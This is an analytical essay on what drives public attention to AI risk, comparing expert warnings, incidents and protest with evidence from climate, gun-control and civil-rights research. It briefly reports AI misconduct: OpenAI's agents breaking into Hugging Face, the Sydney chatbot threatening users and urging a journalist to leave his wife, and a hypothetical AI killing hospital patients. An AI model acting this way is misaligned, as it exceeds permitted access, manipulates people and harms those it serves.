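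The warning also drew attention because the people issuing it were, as Roose described them, in the "unusual position" of arguing that a technology they were racing to build posed grave risks. Newspapers seldom report that environmentalists dislike an oil company, but they would report it if the company's chief executive agreed with them. An executive knows the product from the inside and would normally be expected to praise it, so a warning is surprising and seems to go against the executive's interests. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had previously voiced their concerns only in private. He wanted to correct the impression that only a handful of people in the field were worried.

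### Objections from other experts

The builders' involvement also gave critics their best argument. Goudarzi (2023) asked in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* why the builders had released the technology and kept improving it if they were so frightened.

One answer was that the warnings were marketing. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) recalled its columnist Brian Merchant's argument that talk of apocalypse served the marketing strategy of someone in Altman's position. A system described as powerful enough to end the world also sounds capable of routine office work. The article also quoted the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz, who speculated that AI executives were following social media companies, which had asked for regulation and then got a say in the rules.

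Other critics of the pause letter complained that it distracted people from harm that was already happening. The letter cited a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, and the researchers who wrote that paper objected in a statement on the website of the research institute DAIR (2023). They accepted some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks, but wrote that fearmongering and hype overshadowed these, and that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, such as worker exploitation, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's priorities benefited supporters of the Future of Life Institute, which published it. Musk's foundation was a major donor to that institute, and after the letter came out, news outlets reported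 that he was backing a competitor to ChatGPT.

The organisers answered the complaint about present harms directly. The Future of Life Institute said that discrimination, misinformation and concentrated economic power were deeply concerning too, and that it had supported efforts to address them. Hendrycks wrote that societies can manage several risks at once and that it would be reckless to ignore present harms. On the complaint about hype, the institute conceded that it might be wrong about how soon very powerful AI would arrive, but argued that the implications would be profound if it was right. On money, the Center for AI Safety did not immediately answer when the *Los Angeles Times* asked who funded it.

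Hendrycks is surely right that a society can manage several risks, but front pages and committee hearings have limited space, and the critics were partly complaining about who got it. Researchers can use experiments to test whether warnings of extinction crowd out concern about bias or lead people to worry about both.

The accusations about motives are harder to settle. They are much more plausible against an executive with a product to sell than against Hinton, who gave up his job at Google. But they matter less to attention than to belief, because a warning can get heavy coverage even if the person giving it is insincere. The critics probably kept the subject in the news for longer, since a dispute between recognised experts gives reporters a second story and more people to quote. *The RAS Model*, a paper testing Zaller's theory, reports that he expected opinion to divide along party lines,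 especially among the best informed, when two opposing messages are about equally visible. The 2023 argument between AI researchers did not obviously follow party lines, so that prediction may not apply. Still, a public dispute could leave people both more divided about AI and more attentive to it.

### Warnings in 2025 and 2026

The Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025, although its website gives the date as 22 September. The signatories went further than those of earlier statements and called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. The institute lists 134,015 signatures, about four times as many as for the pause letter.

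Two group statements followed in July 2026. On 13 July, more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates warned that AI could transform the economy faster than the Industrial Revolution had, and told governments to prepare, as the law firm CMS reported in *We Must Act Now* (2026). The second statement, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. All 1,134 people who had signed by that day worked at companies building advanced AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Willison (2026) put the number of signatories at 1,324 by early August and listed OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them.

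The employees' request was modest. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quoted them asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, accurately described these as tools for slowing down if it ever became necessary. But CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) said the signatories were urging the government to slow development so that safety could catch up. Many of CNN's readers will therefore have read a stronger request than the one the employees signed.

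In September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post had more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, as International Business Times reported in *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, though he and Coxon both said that current models could not do it. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

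On 12 September, Amodei published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". The news agency ANI reported that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal on its own. Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, and Musk posted that Amodei was right.

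### Cost, novelty and agreement

These cases suggest three features that might predict how much attention a warning gets, but they can't test those features well. The 134,015 signatures and 125 million views aren't directly comparable, because a signature takes some effort and usually comes from someone who already agrees, while a view may last only a moment. The cases are also well known because they drew attention. Mint notes that other researchers had left Anthropic and OpenAI over safety before Coxon, and a fair test would have to include people who quit and wrote a warning that nobody read.

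**Risk to the speaker.** Anthropic employees receive no shares until they have worked there for six months. Coxon left after four, so he could plausibly say that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. The employees who signed the July letter risked much less, since both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Speaking out had looked riskier two years earlier. Current and former staff said then that broad confidentiality agreements blocked them from voicing their concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

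Giving something up to make a statement may help it draw attention, but it isn't necessary. Altman gave up nothing by signing the extinction statement, and newspapers around the world still covered it. In Zaller's terms, a sacrifice probably increases acceptance more than reception. The shares Coxon gave up make it easier to believe his post's claim that "this is not a marketing stunt", but they do less to explain why so many people saw the post.

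**Novelty.** In 2023, it was new for the heads of the leading AI companies to sign a warning about extinction. By the time Coxon resigned, The National's *AI could kill us all* (2026) described his message as the latest in a series of increasingly dire warnings from inside the industry. If a warning had to make a new claim to draw attention, his should have drawn less than the earlier ones. Some of the novelty was in the source, because few people had seen a researcher quit and a senior colleague who was staying publicly agree with him. The phrase "increasingly dire" suggests that speakers may also keep an old message newsworthy by making it stronger, though they have little room left to do so once someone has said that everyone may die by 2030.

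**Agreement among elites.** Agreement between rivals makes news, at least at first. Altman and Amodei run competing companies, and the fact that both signed the same one-sentence statement in 2023 was part of the story. But Bennett's research suggests that agreement reduces coverage over longer periods, since critics disappeared from the *Times* once Congress stopped fighting over Nicaragua. If the heads of the AI companies and the government all came to agree about pacing AI, reporters might soon have little to report. Agreement could therefore draw attention briefly and disagreement for longer, but the 2026 warnings are too recent to show whether this happens with AI.

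### Why statements depend on events

The Future of Life Institute organised an open letter about AI in 2015, which its *AI FAQ* (2015) describes as an initiative of the institute's founders and Stuart Russell, in collaboration with AI researchers. When the institute issued another letter eight years later, it consulted Russell again, and this time it reported "intense media coverage". The comparison is imperfect because the letters differed in content, but the quality of the experts can hardly explain the change.

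ChatGPT can explain much of the attention these statements drew. More than 100 million people were using the chatbot by January 2023, as Murray wrote shortly after the pause letter came out, and in February Microsoft's version had told a journalist to leave his wife. By Zaller's first axiom, people who engage with an issue are more likely to take in messages about it, so a warning about "powerful digital minds" means more to someone who has recently talked with a chatbot. ChatGPT also made some of the people giving the warnings famous. Zahn introduced Altman to readers as the head of the company behind it, and few of them would otherwise have had a reason to care what he signed.

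Events can also change what prominent people are willing to say. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described Altman as a leading proponent of faster AI development who was rattled by the Hugging Face break-in. He said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and later that the industry might have to pace AI development. Coxon called such incidents "warning shots" that made deals between American laboratories more thinkable. The July letter may not have been a response to the break-in, though. It is about companies automating AI research, and its organisers could have started before OpenAI's disclosure, since collecting more than a thousand signatures takes time. Journalists still connected the two, and CNN's report mentioned the incident in its first lines.

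If statements depend this much on events, the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 explain part of the attention that followed the pause letter. The letter could still explain a large share, because its signatories presented the idea of losing control of AI to people who were already reading about chatbots. Their main contribution may have been to turn existing attention to AI into attention to its risks.

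## How disruption could add attention, and what would show it

Journalists routinely cover senators and chief executives, but protesters usually have to do something unusual to get coverage. Wouters (2013), in *From the Street to the Screen*, compared police records of 4,582 protests in Brussels between 2003 and 2010 with the evening news on Belgium's public broadcaster and its biggest commercial station. Only 11 percent of the protests appeared on either.

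Size had the largest effect on whether a protest was covered. With other characteristics held at their averages, a protest of 25 people or fewer had about a 4 percent chance of coverage, against 51 percent for one of more than 5,000. Disruption roughly tripled the odds, and Wouters put a disruptive protest's chance of coverage at 21 percent. Disruptive protests also got more airtime and made the headlines more often. Journalists look for conflict, novelty and drama, and television journalists also need footage. An arrest gives them both conflict and something to film.

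Small groups have the most to gain from disruption, and most AI protests have been small. However, Wouters's 21 percent figure covers both violent and nonviolent disruption, because he counted thrown eggs, burning cars and injuries along with blocked traffic. He also found that symbolic actions, such as dressing in orange overalls to protest against Guantánamo, could get coverage without arrests. They had a 17 percent chance of being covered, although the stories were neither longer nor more prominent than those about other protests.

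Wouters retells the case of a group opposed to nuclear weapons whose protest combined theatre with arrests. The group picked a summer day when little other news was likely, promised reporters "violence" of some sort, and sent five people over the fence of a weapons plant to throw red paint at a wall. One television station had three crews there. While editing the footage, a reporter remarked that the story was a prime example of creating the news.

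### From coverage to politics

Wasow (2020), in *Agenda Seeding*, explains how such coverage could affect people who never see a protest. In agenda seeding, as he defines it, activists use tactics like disruption to push an issue into the news and try to influence how reporters present it. He divides the process into four periods. First, activists stage something that might make the news. Second, the police or hostile bystanders respond, with or without force. Third, reporters and editors decide how much space to give the story and what to say it is about. Fourth, voters and politicians react to the coverage.

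Civil rights organisers in the American South often scheduled protests for the morning so that film could reach New York in time for the evening news. They chose Selma, Alabama, partly because it was close to television stations in Montgomery and partly because they expected its police chief to lose his temper. In Wasow's model, police violence against peaceful protesters increases coverage and keeps it focused on the protesters' demands, while violence by protesters shifts it to disorder. He reports that American data from 1960 to 1972 support this.

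The theory may not carry over well to AI. Wasow wrote about a minority that faced discriminatory laws. When a policeman beat a marcher in Selma, viewers saw the injustice the march was about, but they learn nothing about AI from seeing a policeman lead someone away from OpenAI's door. The police are also likely to be polite, and Wasow expects less coverage when nobody uses force. He cites a reporter who found even an unprecedented picket line in Mississippi a dull story.

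*From protest to agenda building* (2001), a study of demonstrations in Washington, found that media reports may portray protests in ways that undermine a movement's agenda. For example, a story about a blockade of an AI company might be mostly about traffic and trespassing charges, in which case it would count as coverage of the protest but hardly as attention to AI risk.

### Three ways protest could add to attention

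If some of the coverage does concern AI risk, the amount of attention it adds may depend on how much the subject is already getting. There are at least three possibilities, illustrated below with hypothetical numbers.

In an **additive** model, each action brings a fixed amount of attention, whatever else is happening. If a blockade adds 5 points, attention goes from 10 to 15 in a quiet week and from 100 to 105 in a busy one. This would be roughly true if editors judged each protest on its own merits and always had room for another story.

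**Saturating.** Attention has a ceiling, because front pages and people's patience are limited. One way to write this is

attention = 100(1 − *e*^−*x*)

where *x* is the sum of all the inputs, meaning events, statements and protests together, and *e* is about 2.718. Attention is zero when *x* is zero, then approaches 100 without reaching it. Take a protest worth 0.2. If *x* is 0.3 without it, the protest raises attention from about 26 to 39, a gain of 13 points. If *x* is already 2, the same protest raises attention from about 86.5 to 89, a gain of only 2.5. In both cases it takes up about 18 percent of the room that was left.

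Disruption could have a **conditional** effect, where protest increases the attention that events draw but does little without them. For example, if organised protest multiplies an event's attention by 1.2, it adds 2 points to an event that would have drawn 10, 20 points to one that would have drawn 100, and nothing when there is no event. Protest could have this effect if organisers explain an event's significance to people who would otherwise have missed it, or give reporters a reason to return to the event.

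| | Added in a quiet period | Added in a busy period |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 5 | 5 |
| Saturating | about 13 | about 2.5 |
| Conditional | 2 | 20 |

The table can show only the direction of the change, not which kind of protest is most effective, because its rows use different made-up scales. If protests add less attention when people are already talking about AI (saturation), activists should act when nobody is. If protests add more attention after a major event (a conditional effect), activists should wait for something like the Hugging Face break-in and act immediately. Researchers can test which explanation is right by comparing how much attention similar protests add in quiet and busy periods.

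### Mistakes the comparison has to avoid

This comparison requires the average attention in quiet weeks with and without a protest, and in busy weeks with and without one. Comparing only the busy weeks that had protests with the quiet weeks that had none would credit the protests with attention that the event drew. This mistake is easy to make because activists often protest in response to the news.

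Percentages can also mislead. If protest raises the number of stories from 10 to 12 in quiet weeks and from 100 to 120 in busy ones, the increase is 20 percent in both cases. A researcher using percentages or logarithms might conclude that protest has the same effect in quiet and busy weeks, although it adds ten times as many stories in the busy ones.

Coverage of a protest also depends on what else is in the news. In *Political Processes and Local Newspaper Coverage of Protest Events*, Oliver and Maney (2000) found that newspapers in Madison, Wisconsin, covered protests less while the state legislature was in session, after controlling for the protests' subjects. Yet protests about legislative issues got the most coverage. In *Images of protest*, McCarthy, McPhail and Smith compared police and media records of demonstrations in Washington in 1982 and 1991. The strongest predictors of coverage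 were a demonstration's size and its importance to the issues then in the news. An AI protest may therefore get more coverage in a week when AI is already a major story than in a week dominated by news about a war.

These results seem to favour the conditional possibility, as long as the news is about the protesters' own subject. But they concern whether a protest gets covered, not how much attention it adds to the issue. A newspaper with three pages on a hacking incident may well cover a protest outside the company responsible, then drop a computer scientist's column to make room. AI risk would then get no more space than it would have had without the protest. So high coverage of protests in busy weeks is also compatible with saturation.

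Wouters provides some evidence for crowding out. Brussels protests were more likely to reach television at weekends, even after he controlled for their size, and he attributes this to there being less other news. This finding concerns competition from all other stories, though, and doesn't show whether an audience can tire of one subject.

If protest does benefit from an event, the benefit may not last long. *In the Spotlight* (Hellmeier, Weidmann and Geelmuyden Rød, 2018) examined protests in authoritarian countries from 2003 to 2012. After one widely covered protest, the international media gave later protests in the same country more coverage than their size or level of violence would explain, but the effect quickly faded. The paper cites an earlier finding that a wave of news lasts about three weeks on average. Although the trigger in this study was another protest, not an accident or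 a product launch, a blockade three months after an AI incident probably shouldn't count as a test of whether protest benefits from an event.

### What writers on AI safety expect

People who worry about AI often talk about "warning shots", lesser failures that alert the world before a catastrophe. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, thinks many of her colleagues are relying on these too much. She argues that an event works as a warning only for people who already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and see what to do next.

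Elmore imagines an AI system that kills several thousand patients in intensive care. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update. By the time investigators find the cause, most of the public has settled on another explanation or lost interest. She contrasts this with her own reaction to ChatGPT. She knew enough about linguistics to see why a machine that could hold a conversation was alarming, so she left her job in another field and started campaigning.

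Elmore's claim is a version of the conditional possibility with a delay, in which campaigning during quiet periods has its effect when an event later occurs. If Elmore is right, a study that measures attention only in the week of a protest could miss the effect of a protest that prepared people for an event a year later. Testing this would require comparing how places or groups with different amounts of earlier campaigning responded to the same event.

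Her argument is hard to test after the fact, because poor preparation could explain any event's failure to alarm people. A fair test would have to measure preparation beforehand, perhaps by asking people what they would take as evidence that AI is dangerous. Her own story is weak evidence, because plenty of linguists presumably knew what she knew and most of them stayed in their jobs. The argument also doesn't favour disruption in particular, since the groundwork she recommends is mostly conversations, petitions and volunteering.

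Johannes Ackva made a related argument on the forum LessWrong. If an incident makes people more concerned about extinction from AI, he argued, an existing movement that can build on that concern will be very valuable. His example was the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima in Japan. There were mass protests in Germany, which had a strong environmental movement, but he said almost nothing happened in other countries.

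That is the right kind of comparison, because the shock was the same everywhere and the movements differed. But the countries also differed in other ways. Germans may have had a strong movement because they already distrusted nuclear power, and that distrust could explain the protests. "Almost nothing" is also too strong, since Italians voted overwhelmingly against nuclear power that June. Still, the German case is some evidence that organisation helps.

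Another participant in the discussion doubted that big protests need years of small ones. He had taken part in campaigns over internet freedom and a German railway station, and remembered them as large almost from the start. He thought big protests instead follow heavy coverage in the news and on social media. Ackva answered that the station protests drew on a long history of environmental protest in southern Germany. They may both be right, since people can carry the habit of protesting from one cause to another. If so, AI campaigners might not need a standing movement of their own.

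In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". In Gwern's view, people who say they will take a risk seriously after a warning shot are saying that they will be convinced by whatever convinces them. When a warning shot occurs, by definition nothing terrible has happened yet, so they can look at the near miss and conclude that the danger was overblown.

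Gwern's example is Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot persona that told a journalist to leave his wife. It also threatened users, who found the threats funny because they knew it could not carry them out. Microsoft treated the behaviour as a bug to patch, and others turned it into memes. Gwern compares this to the way industrial accidents develop, in which small faults do no immediate harm, people get used to them, and only the investigators see them as warnings.

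Birkland's term *potential* focusing event avoids the circularity but does not address Gwern's other point. The equations above give each event a fixed value, but it is unclear what value to give an event that half the public takes as proof of safety. Campaigners could change that value by arguing over what the event means, which is a reason to expect their effect to be conditional. Gwern does not claim that they would win the argument.

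Gwern goes too far in predicting that there will be no warning shots. After the Hugging Face break-in, one of the investigators and Jacob Coxon both used the term. But both had thought about AI risk for years, so their reactions fit Elmore's claim about preparation and are weak evidence of how people who had never considered it took the news.

### Whether activism discredits the cause

Ruthenis (2025), in *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, favours reaching the general public but thinks protest is premature. He sees protest as a way to start a cascade, in which a few people turn out alone, others join once they see those few, and still others join once the crowd has grown. He thinks this can't work if most people have no opinion about AI. He also believes that persuasion works best the first time someone hears an argument, so people who first hear about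 extinction risk from "those crazy fringe protestors" will be harder to persuade later.

When a reader called this a strong conclusion with no evidence, Ruthenis conceded that his intuition might be wrong, and later said it was not obvious whether the net effect was positive or negative. Another participant suggested that Ruthenis hand out flyers in a busy street and record the responses, and predicted that a quarter to a half of passers-by would be open to the idea of extinction risk. They also wrote that even people who dislike protesters may conclude that more needs to be done. These views were all guesses, since nobody in the exchange had run a study.

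Ruthenis worries mainly about belief, not attention. A protest could put AI risk on the front page and also make readers less inclined to believe in it, so a rise in coverage would not prove him wrong. Testing his view would require an experiment that measures both how much priority people give the issue and whether they agree with the protesters. His premise that most people had no view was plausible when he wrote in early 2025, but it is weaker now because far more of them have heard about dangerous AI. Fewer people will now hear the argument for the first time from a protester.

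Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* opposes efforts to make AI safety a popular cause and use the resulting pressure on politicians, warning that advocates are "summoning spirits" they cannot control. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a response to an attack linked to fears about AI, draws nearly the opposite lesson. It suggests that people focused on extinction sounded the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn anxiety and anger into political action.

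Both pieces assume that attention can rise without anyone being able to direct it, and neither gives a reason to expect attention to saturate. The danger they describe could be greatest when protest draws the most attention. If an event makes millions of people afraid, a movement could direct that fear towards legislation, or a few individuals could act on it violently. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that an activist had purportedly made. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence, but such statements compete with the threat itself for coverage.

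Supporters of protest sometimes say that it strengthens other kinds of advocacy. A participant in the same discussion described different approaches as "generally multiplicative and complementary". If "multiplicative" is meant literally, protest could also weaken other advocacy. A protest might multiply the effect of a scientist's warning by 1.2, but it might instead multiply it by 0.8, and the harm would be greater the more attention the scientist had drawn.

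### Attention that does not depend on AI companies

A separate argument for protest is that it can draw attention to AI risk without relying on AI companies. Much of the news about AI risk comes from those companies, through product releases, incident reports and warnings from executives and employees. If those people stop talking or the companies stop disclosing incidents, attention could fall while the danger stays the same. Protesters can choose their own dates and don't need a company's permission to speak. Wasow offers some theoretical support, concluding that elites may dominate political communication but "hold no monopoly" on it.

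An independent source could also be more credible. Ruthenis suspects that AI companies exaggerate how close they are to very powerful systems to attract investment. Someone who shares this suspicion has a reason to discount Altman's warnings that doesn't apply to a student blocking his door.

But independence from the companies is a matter of degree, and opponents will dispute it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that political fundraising groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump accuse AI safety advocates of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. Two of the movement's most influential donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. Readers who distrust the company's warnings may distrust the protesters as well, although none of this shows that the protesters work for Anthropic.

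Attention can also come from sources other than protest. *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)*, a blog post from the research group Rethink Priorities, describes a point at which concern about extreme AI risk is high enough to make extreme countermeasures possible. An AI failure could cause such a moment, and so could a social event such as the publication of new books. Academics and journalists can also raise the subject without waiting for a company to do so.

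The argument from independence also depends on which of the three possibilities is true. Under saturation, protest would be most useful when the companies are silent, because *x* would be low and each protest would add a lot of attention. If protest only multiplies the attention that events draw, a company that conceals its failures also makes protest much less effective, and Ackva's standing movement could do little until somebody leaked the news.

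## Studies of other issues that compare events, elites and protest

Researchers need to follow an issue for years, through quiet periods and busy ones, to estimate how much attention protest adds. AI risk has not been prominent for long enough, but climate change, gun control and civil rights have. Most studies of such issues examine a single cause of attention. Researchers who measured only protest would attribute to it some of the attention that an accident or a president's speech had drawn, so only the few studies that measure at least two causes together are useful here.

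### Climate concern in the United States

Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, tried to explain why Americans' concern about climate change rose and fell between January 2002 and December 2010. They merged 74 surveys into a quarterly index that roughly tracks the percentage of Americans who saw it as a serious threat. The index stayed between about 41 and 45 until the end of 2005, climbed to about 53 by the third quarter of 2007 and fell below 45 by the end of 2008, according to *Political leaders play key role in how worried Americans are* (2012), a press release from Jenkins's university, Ohio State.

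The researchers compared five possible influences on the index. Solving for Pattern's *Robert Brulle* (2013), a blog post that quotes the paper at length, lists how they measured each one:

- **Extreme weather:** a general index of climate extremes, plus separate measures of heat, heavy rain and drought.
- **Scientific information:** articles on climate change in the journal *Science*, stories in 15 popular science magazines, and the release of major scientific assessments.
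- **Media coverage:** a single index that adds up stories on the evening news of three television networks, in *The New York Times*, and in three news magazines.
- **Advocacy:** stories in 12 environmental and six conservative magazines, and mentions in the *Times* of *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 film about global warming.
- **Elite cues:** press releases from members of Congress, their votes on climate bills, and the number of congressional hearings.

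They also included unemployment, economic output, war deaths and the price of oil, since a recession or a war could change how much people worry about the climate.

Elite cues had the largest effect on concern about climate change, followed by the economy. Media coverage also had an effect, but it mostly followed what politicians and advocates were saying. Scientific information had very little effect, and extreme weather had none. Concern peaked in 2006 and 2007, when Republicans and Democrats in Congress agreed most about the climate and Republican senators such as John McCain were working with Democrats on legislation. It fell as the parties moved apart and the economy went into recession.

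The analysis explained nearly 80 percent of the variation in concern, a figure that State of the Planet (2012), a Columbia University site, also reported. That is less impressive than it sounds, because nine years contain only 36 quarters and the list above, with the four economic and war measures, comes to 18 variables. If all 18 went into one regression, random numbers in their place would explain about half of the variation on average (18 ÷ 35).

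The ranking also depends on the choice of model. Concern in one quarter resembles concern in the quarter before, so Brulle and colleagues tried adding the previous quarter's index as a variable. Every other variable, including elite cues, then lost statistical significance. The researchers left this version out of their main results, citing methodological work showing that such a term can wrongly suppress the effects of variables that trend over time. Their defence is reasonable, and the check doesn't prove that elite cues had no effect. But a reader who prefers the other model would conclude that the study found no significant drivers of concern, and 36 quarters of data are too few to tell which model is right.

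Its evidence on events is weaker still. The weather variables mostly measure how much of the country was unusually hot, wet or dry, and a warm quarter is not a focusing event. Hurricanes come much closer, and the researchers built a measure of major hurricanes that reached land. But it was negatively associated with concern and overlapped with the other weather variables, so they did not publish the estimates. When two of the three researchers later extended the data to 2013 and used a different model, they found that weather influenced concern, as did elite cues, advocacy and the economy. They warned that even 52 quarters were too few for robust conclusions about causes, and that their fullest model probably had too many variables for the data.

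Elites and advocates are also hard to separate. Brulle told an interviewer that Gore's film had a significant effect on concern, mainly through press coverage rather than the number of people who saw it. The study counts the film as advocacy, but Gore was a former vice president and presidential candidate, so it was arguably an elite statement, and newspaper mentions of it are a form of media coverage. Moving this variable to another category could change how much advocacy appears to matter.

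None of the variables measures protest. Brulle and Jenkins wrote in a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network that political conflicts "are ultimately resolved through mobilization and activism". They may be right, but a count of magazine articles can't test that claim. The study is evidence that politicians influenced concern about the climate more than weather or scientific reports did, but it doesn't show what effect a march or a blockade would have added.

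### Why controlling for coverage hides the effect of protest

Adding a protest variable to a study like this would not be enough to measure the effect of protest, because the model already controls for media coverage. Most people learn of a blockade from the news. A regression that holds coverage constant compares people's concern in weeks with a blockade to their concern in other weeks with the same number of stories. This removes the main way a blockade could have affected them.

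Suppose that a protest produces *a* extra stories, that each story raises concern by *b* points, and that the protest also raises concern by *d* points directly, for example among passers-by. Then

total effect = *d* + (*a* × *b*)

A regression that controls for coverage estimates only *d*, the protest's direct effect. If a blockade leads to 10 stories, each story raises concern by 0.2 points and hardly anyone sees the blockade in person, the blockade raises concern by about 2 points, but its estimated effect is close to zero. A researcher might then report that coverage drives concern and protest doesn't, even though the protest caused the coverage.

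The estimate can even be negative. Suppose an AI accident also produces 10 stories, and raises concern by a further 3 points because people talk about it at work. Concern then rises by 2 points in a week with only a blockade and by 5 in a week with only an accident. If the researcher has no measure of accidents, the only recorded difference between the two weeks is the blockade, since each has 10 stories. The blockade then appears to reduce concern by 3 points when it actually added 2.

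Leaving coverage out of the regression solves this problem, but researchers still need controls because accidents cause both protests and public concern. They can control for events that occurred or were scheduled before the protest, such as an accident, a product launch or a hearing. They can usually also include coverage from the previous week, unless the organisers were already promoting their action, but not coverage from the week of the protest.

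The same reasoning applies to elite statements. If a senator gives a speech about AI because protesters occupied a lobby, the speech is part of the protest's effect, and an analysis that holds speeches constant would leave that part out.

Researchers can estimate each step separately to learn how protest works, not only how much it adds. They model what drives coverage and how coverage affects concern, then multiply the two effects. The later climate analysis took this approach. It works only if the researchers have measured everything important that affects both coverage and concern, which is difficult when the news changes daily.

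### Protesters and presidents on gun control

Corwin Smidt, a political scientist at Michigan State University, compared protest with both events and elites in *Not All News Is the Same* (2011). In 2000, three kinds of news about gun control came in quick succession: a string of school shootings, President Clinton's campaign on the issue, and the Million Mom March, a demonstration in Washington for stricter gun laws. Smidt used daily polls to estimate how coverage of each affected the issue's place on the public agenda.

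Coverage of the march had more influence than coverage of the shootings, and Clinton's campaign had the least. Smidt also studied the 2009 protests over health care reform and again found that coverage of citizens' demonstrations was more strongly associated with the public agenda than news about the president. In its account of the study, Michigan State University reported that stories about the debate in Washington had little or no effect on opinion polls in either case. Smidt suggested that people may have had too much news from Washington.

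Smidt's study is the most direct evidence that protest can draw attention that events and prominent voices do not. Smidt also avoided the problem of controlling for coverage, because he divided coverage by subject and measured the stories about the protest. But he compared only stories that journalists had decided to run, and did not study why they chose them. Presidents get on the news far more easily than protesters do. If 10 stories about a march each raised attention by 0.3 points, and 100 stories about a president each raised it by 0.05, the march would have more influence per story but the president would have more in total (5 points against 3).

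Some of the march's apparent influence could have come from the shootings that preceded it. Its founder started organising after a gunman attacked a Jewish community centre in Los Angeles in 1999, and by the time the marchers reached Washington, the school shootings had been in the news for months. People who already had guns on their minds may have been readier to notice a protest about them. This would fit the conditional possibility, in which protest multiplies the attention that events draw. With only one march, there is no way to check what influence it would have had in a year without shootings.

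The march was also lawful and enormous, so it is weak evidence about what a few people could achieve by blocking a door. The health care protests are a closer parallel to disruption, because opponents of the reform shouted down members of Congress at public meetings that summer.

Smidt's results differ from those of the climate study, in which politicians mattered most, partly because the two studies measured different things. Brulle and colleagues tracked how serious people believed the threat was, while Smidt tracked whether an issue was on people's minds. Another presidential speech about guns may do little to change either. The elites also differed. The climate study measured what members of both parties did over months, and concern rose when they agreed, whereas Clinton was one side of a familiar argument. A warning signed jointly by the heads of rival AI companies is more like agreement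 between the parties than a speech by Clinton, at least while such warnings are rare.

### Civil rights protest and the murder of Martin Luther King

Wasow asked whether protests by Black Americans in the 1960s changed what newspapers covered, what members of Congress talked about and how white people voted. He did not treat protest and elites as rival causes. If the protests changed what members of Congress talked about, some elite statements of that decade were effects of protest.

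According to a summary of his estimates on PoliSciData, a site for students of political analysis, nonviolent protest was associated with an increase of 1.6 to 2.5 percent in the Democratic share of the presidential vote in nearby counties. Violence by protesters also drew attention, but in 1968 it probably shifted white voters 1.5 to 7.9 percent towards the Republicans, perhaps enough to decide the election.

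The 1968 estimate comes from an unusually good comparison. King's assassination in April was national news, so people in every county experienced the same event. Riots followed in some cities but not in others, partly because fewer people go out in the rain. Wasow used rainfall to separate the effect of the riots from that of the assassination. Campaigners against AI would also like to know what protest adds after an event, but Wasow estimated the effect of violent protest on votes, not attention. Rainfall is also an imperfect tool, since the same storm can cover a whole region whose voters were already moving in one direction.

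Wasow's estimate for nonviolent protest lacks that advantage, because organisers chose where to march and may have preferred places where opinion was already changing. His data also don't separate disruption from lawful marches as this question requires, since civil rights campaigners used both, often in the same town and week.

In an article by Blei on the study, the political scientist Ryan Enos urged caution about drawing lessons for the present. He pointed out that racial tension in the 1960s was near its peak for the century and that the riots then were far more destructive than recent ones. Few people in 2026 feel as strongly about AI as Americans then felt about race, so protesters against AI have less anger to provoke and probably less support to gain.

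### Protest and parliaments in Europe

*The Media as a Dual Mediator of the Political Agenda Setting Effect* (Vliegenthart, Walgrave and colleagues, 2016) combined records of protests, news and parliamentary questions in six Western European countries. Members of parliament asked more questions about an issue when protests on it received more media attention.

Vliegenthart and colleagues describe the effect of protest on parliament as indirect, and the word "dual" in the title refers to the media's two roles in it. Journalists first decided whether to cover a protest. Coverage of the protest was then associated with more coverage of the issue in general, and parliament responded to that. An indirect effect is still an effect, so concluding that protest has no effect once coverage is accounted for would be the mistake described above. If protesters against AI got a newspaper to run a series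 on dangerous models, and members of parliament asked questions about the series, the protest would have contributed to those questions.

Protests that received media coverage were more strongly linked to general coverage of their issue in majoritarian countries, where one party usually governs alone, than in consensus democracies, where parties share power. Britain is majoritarian and the Netherlands is a consensus democracy, so a PauseAI protest in London might lead to more general coverage of AI risk than an identical one in Utrecht.

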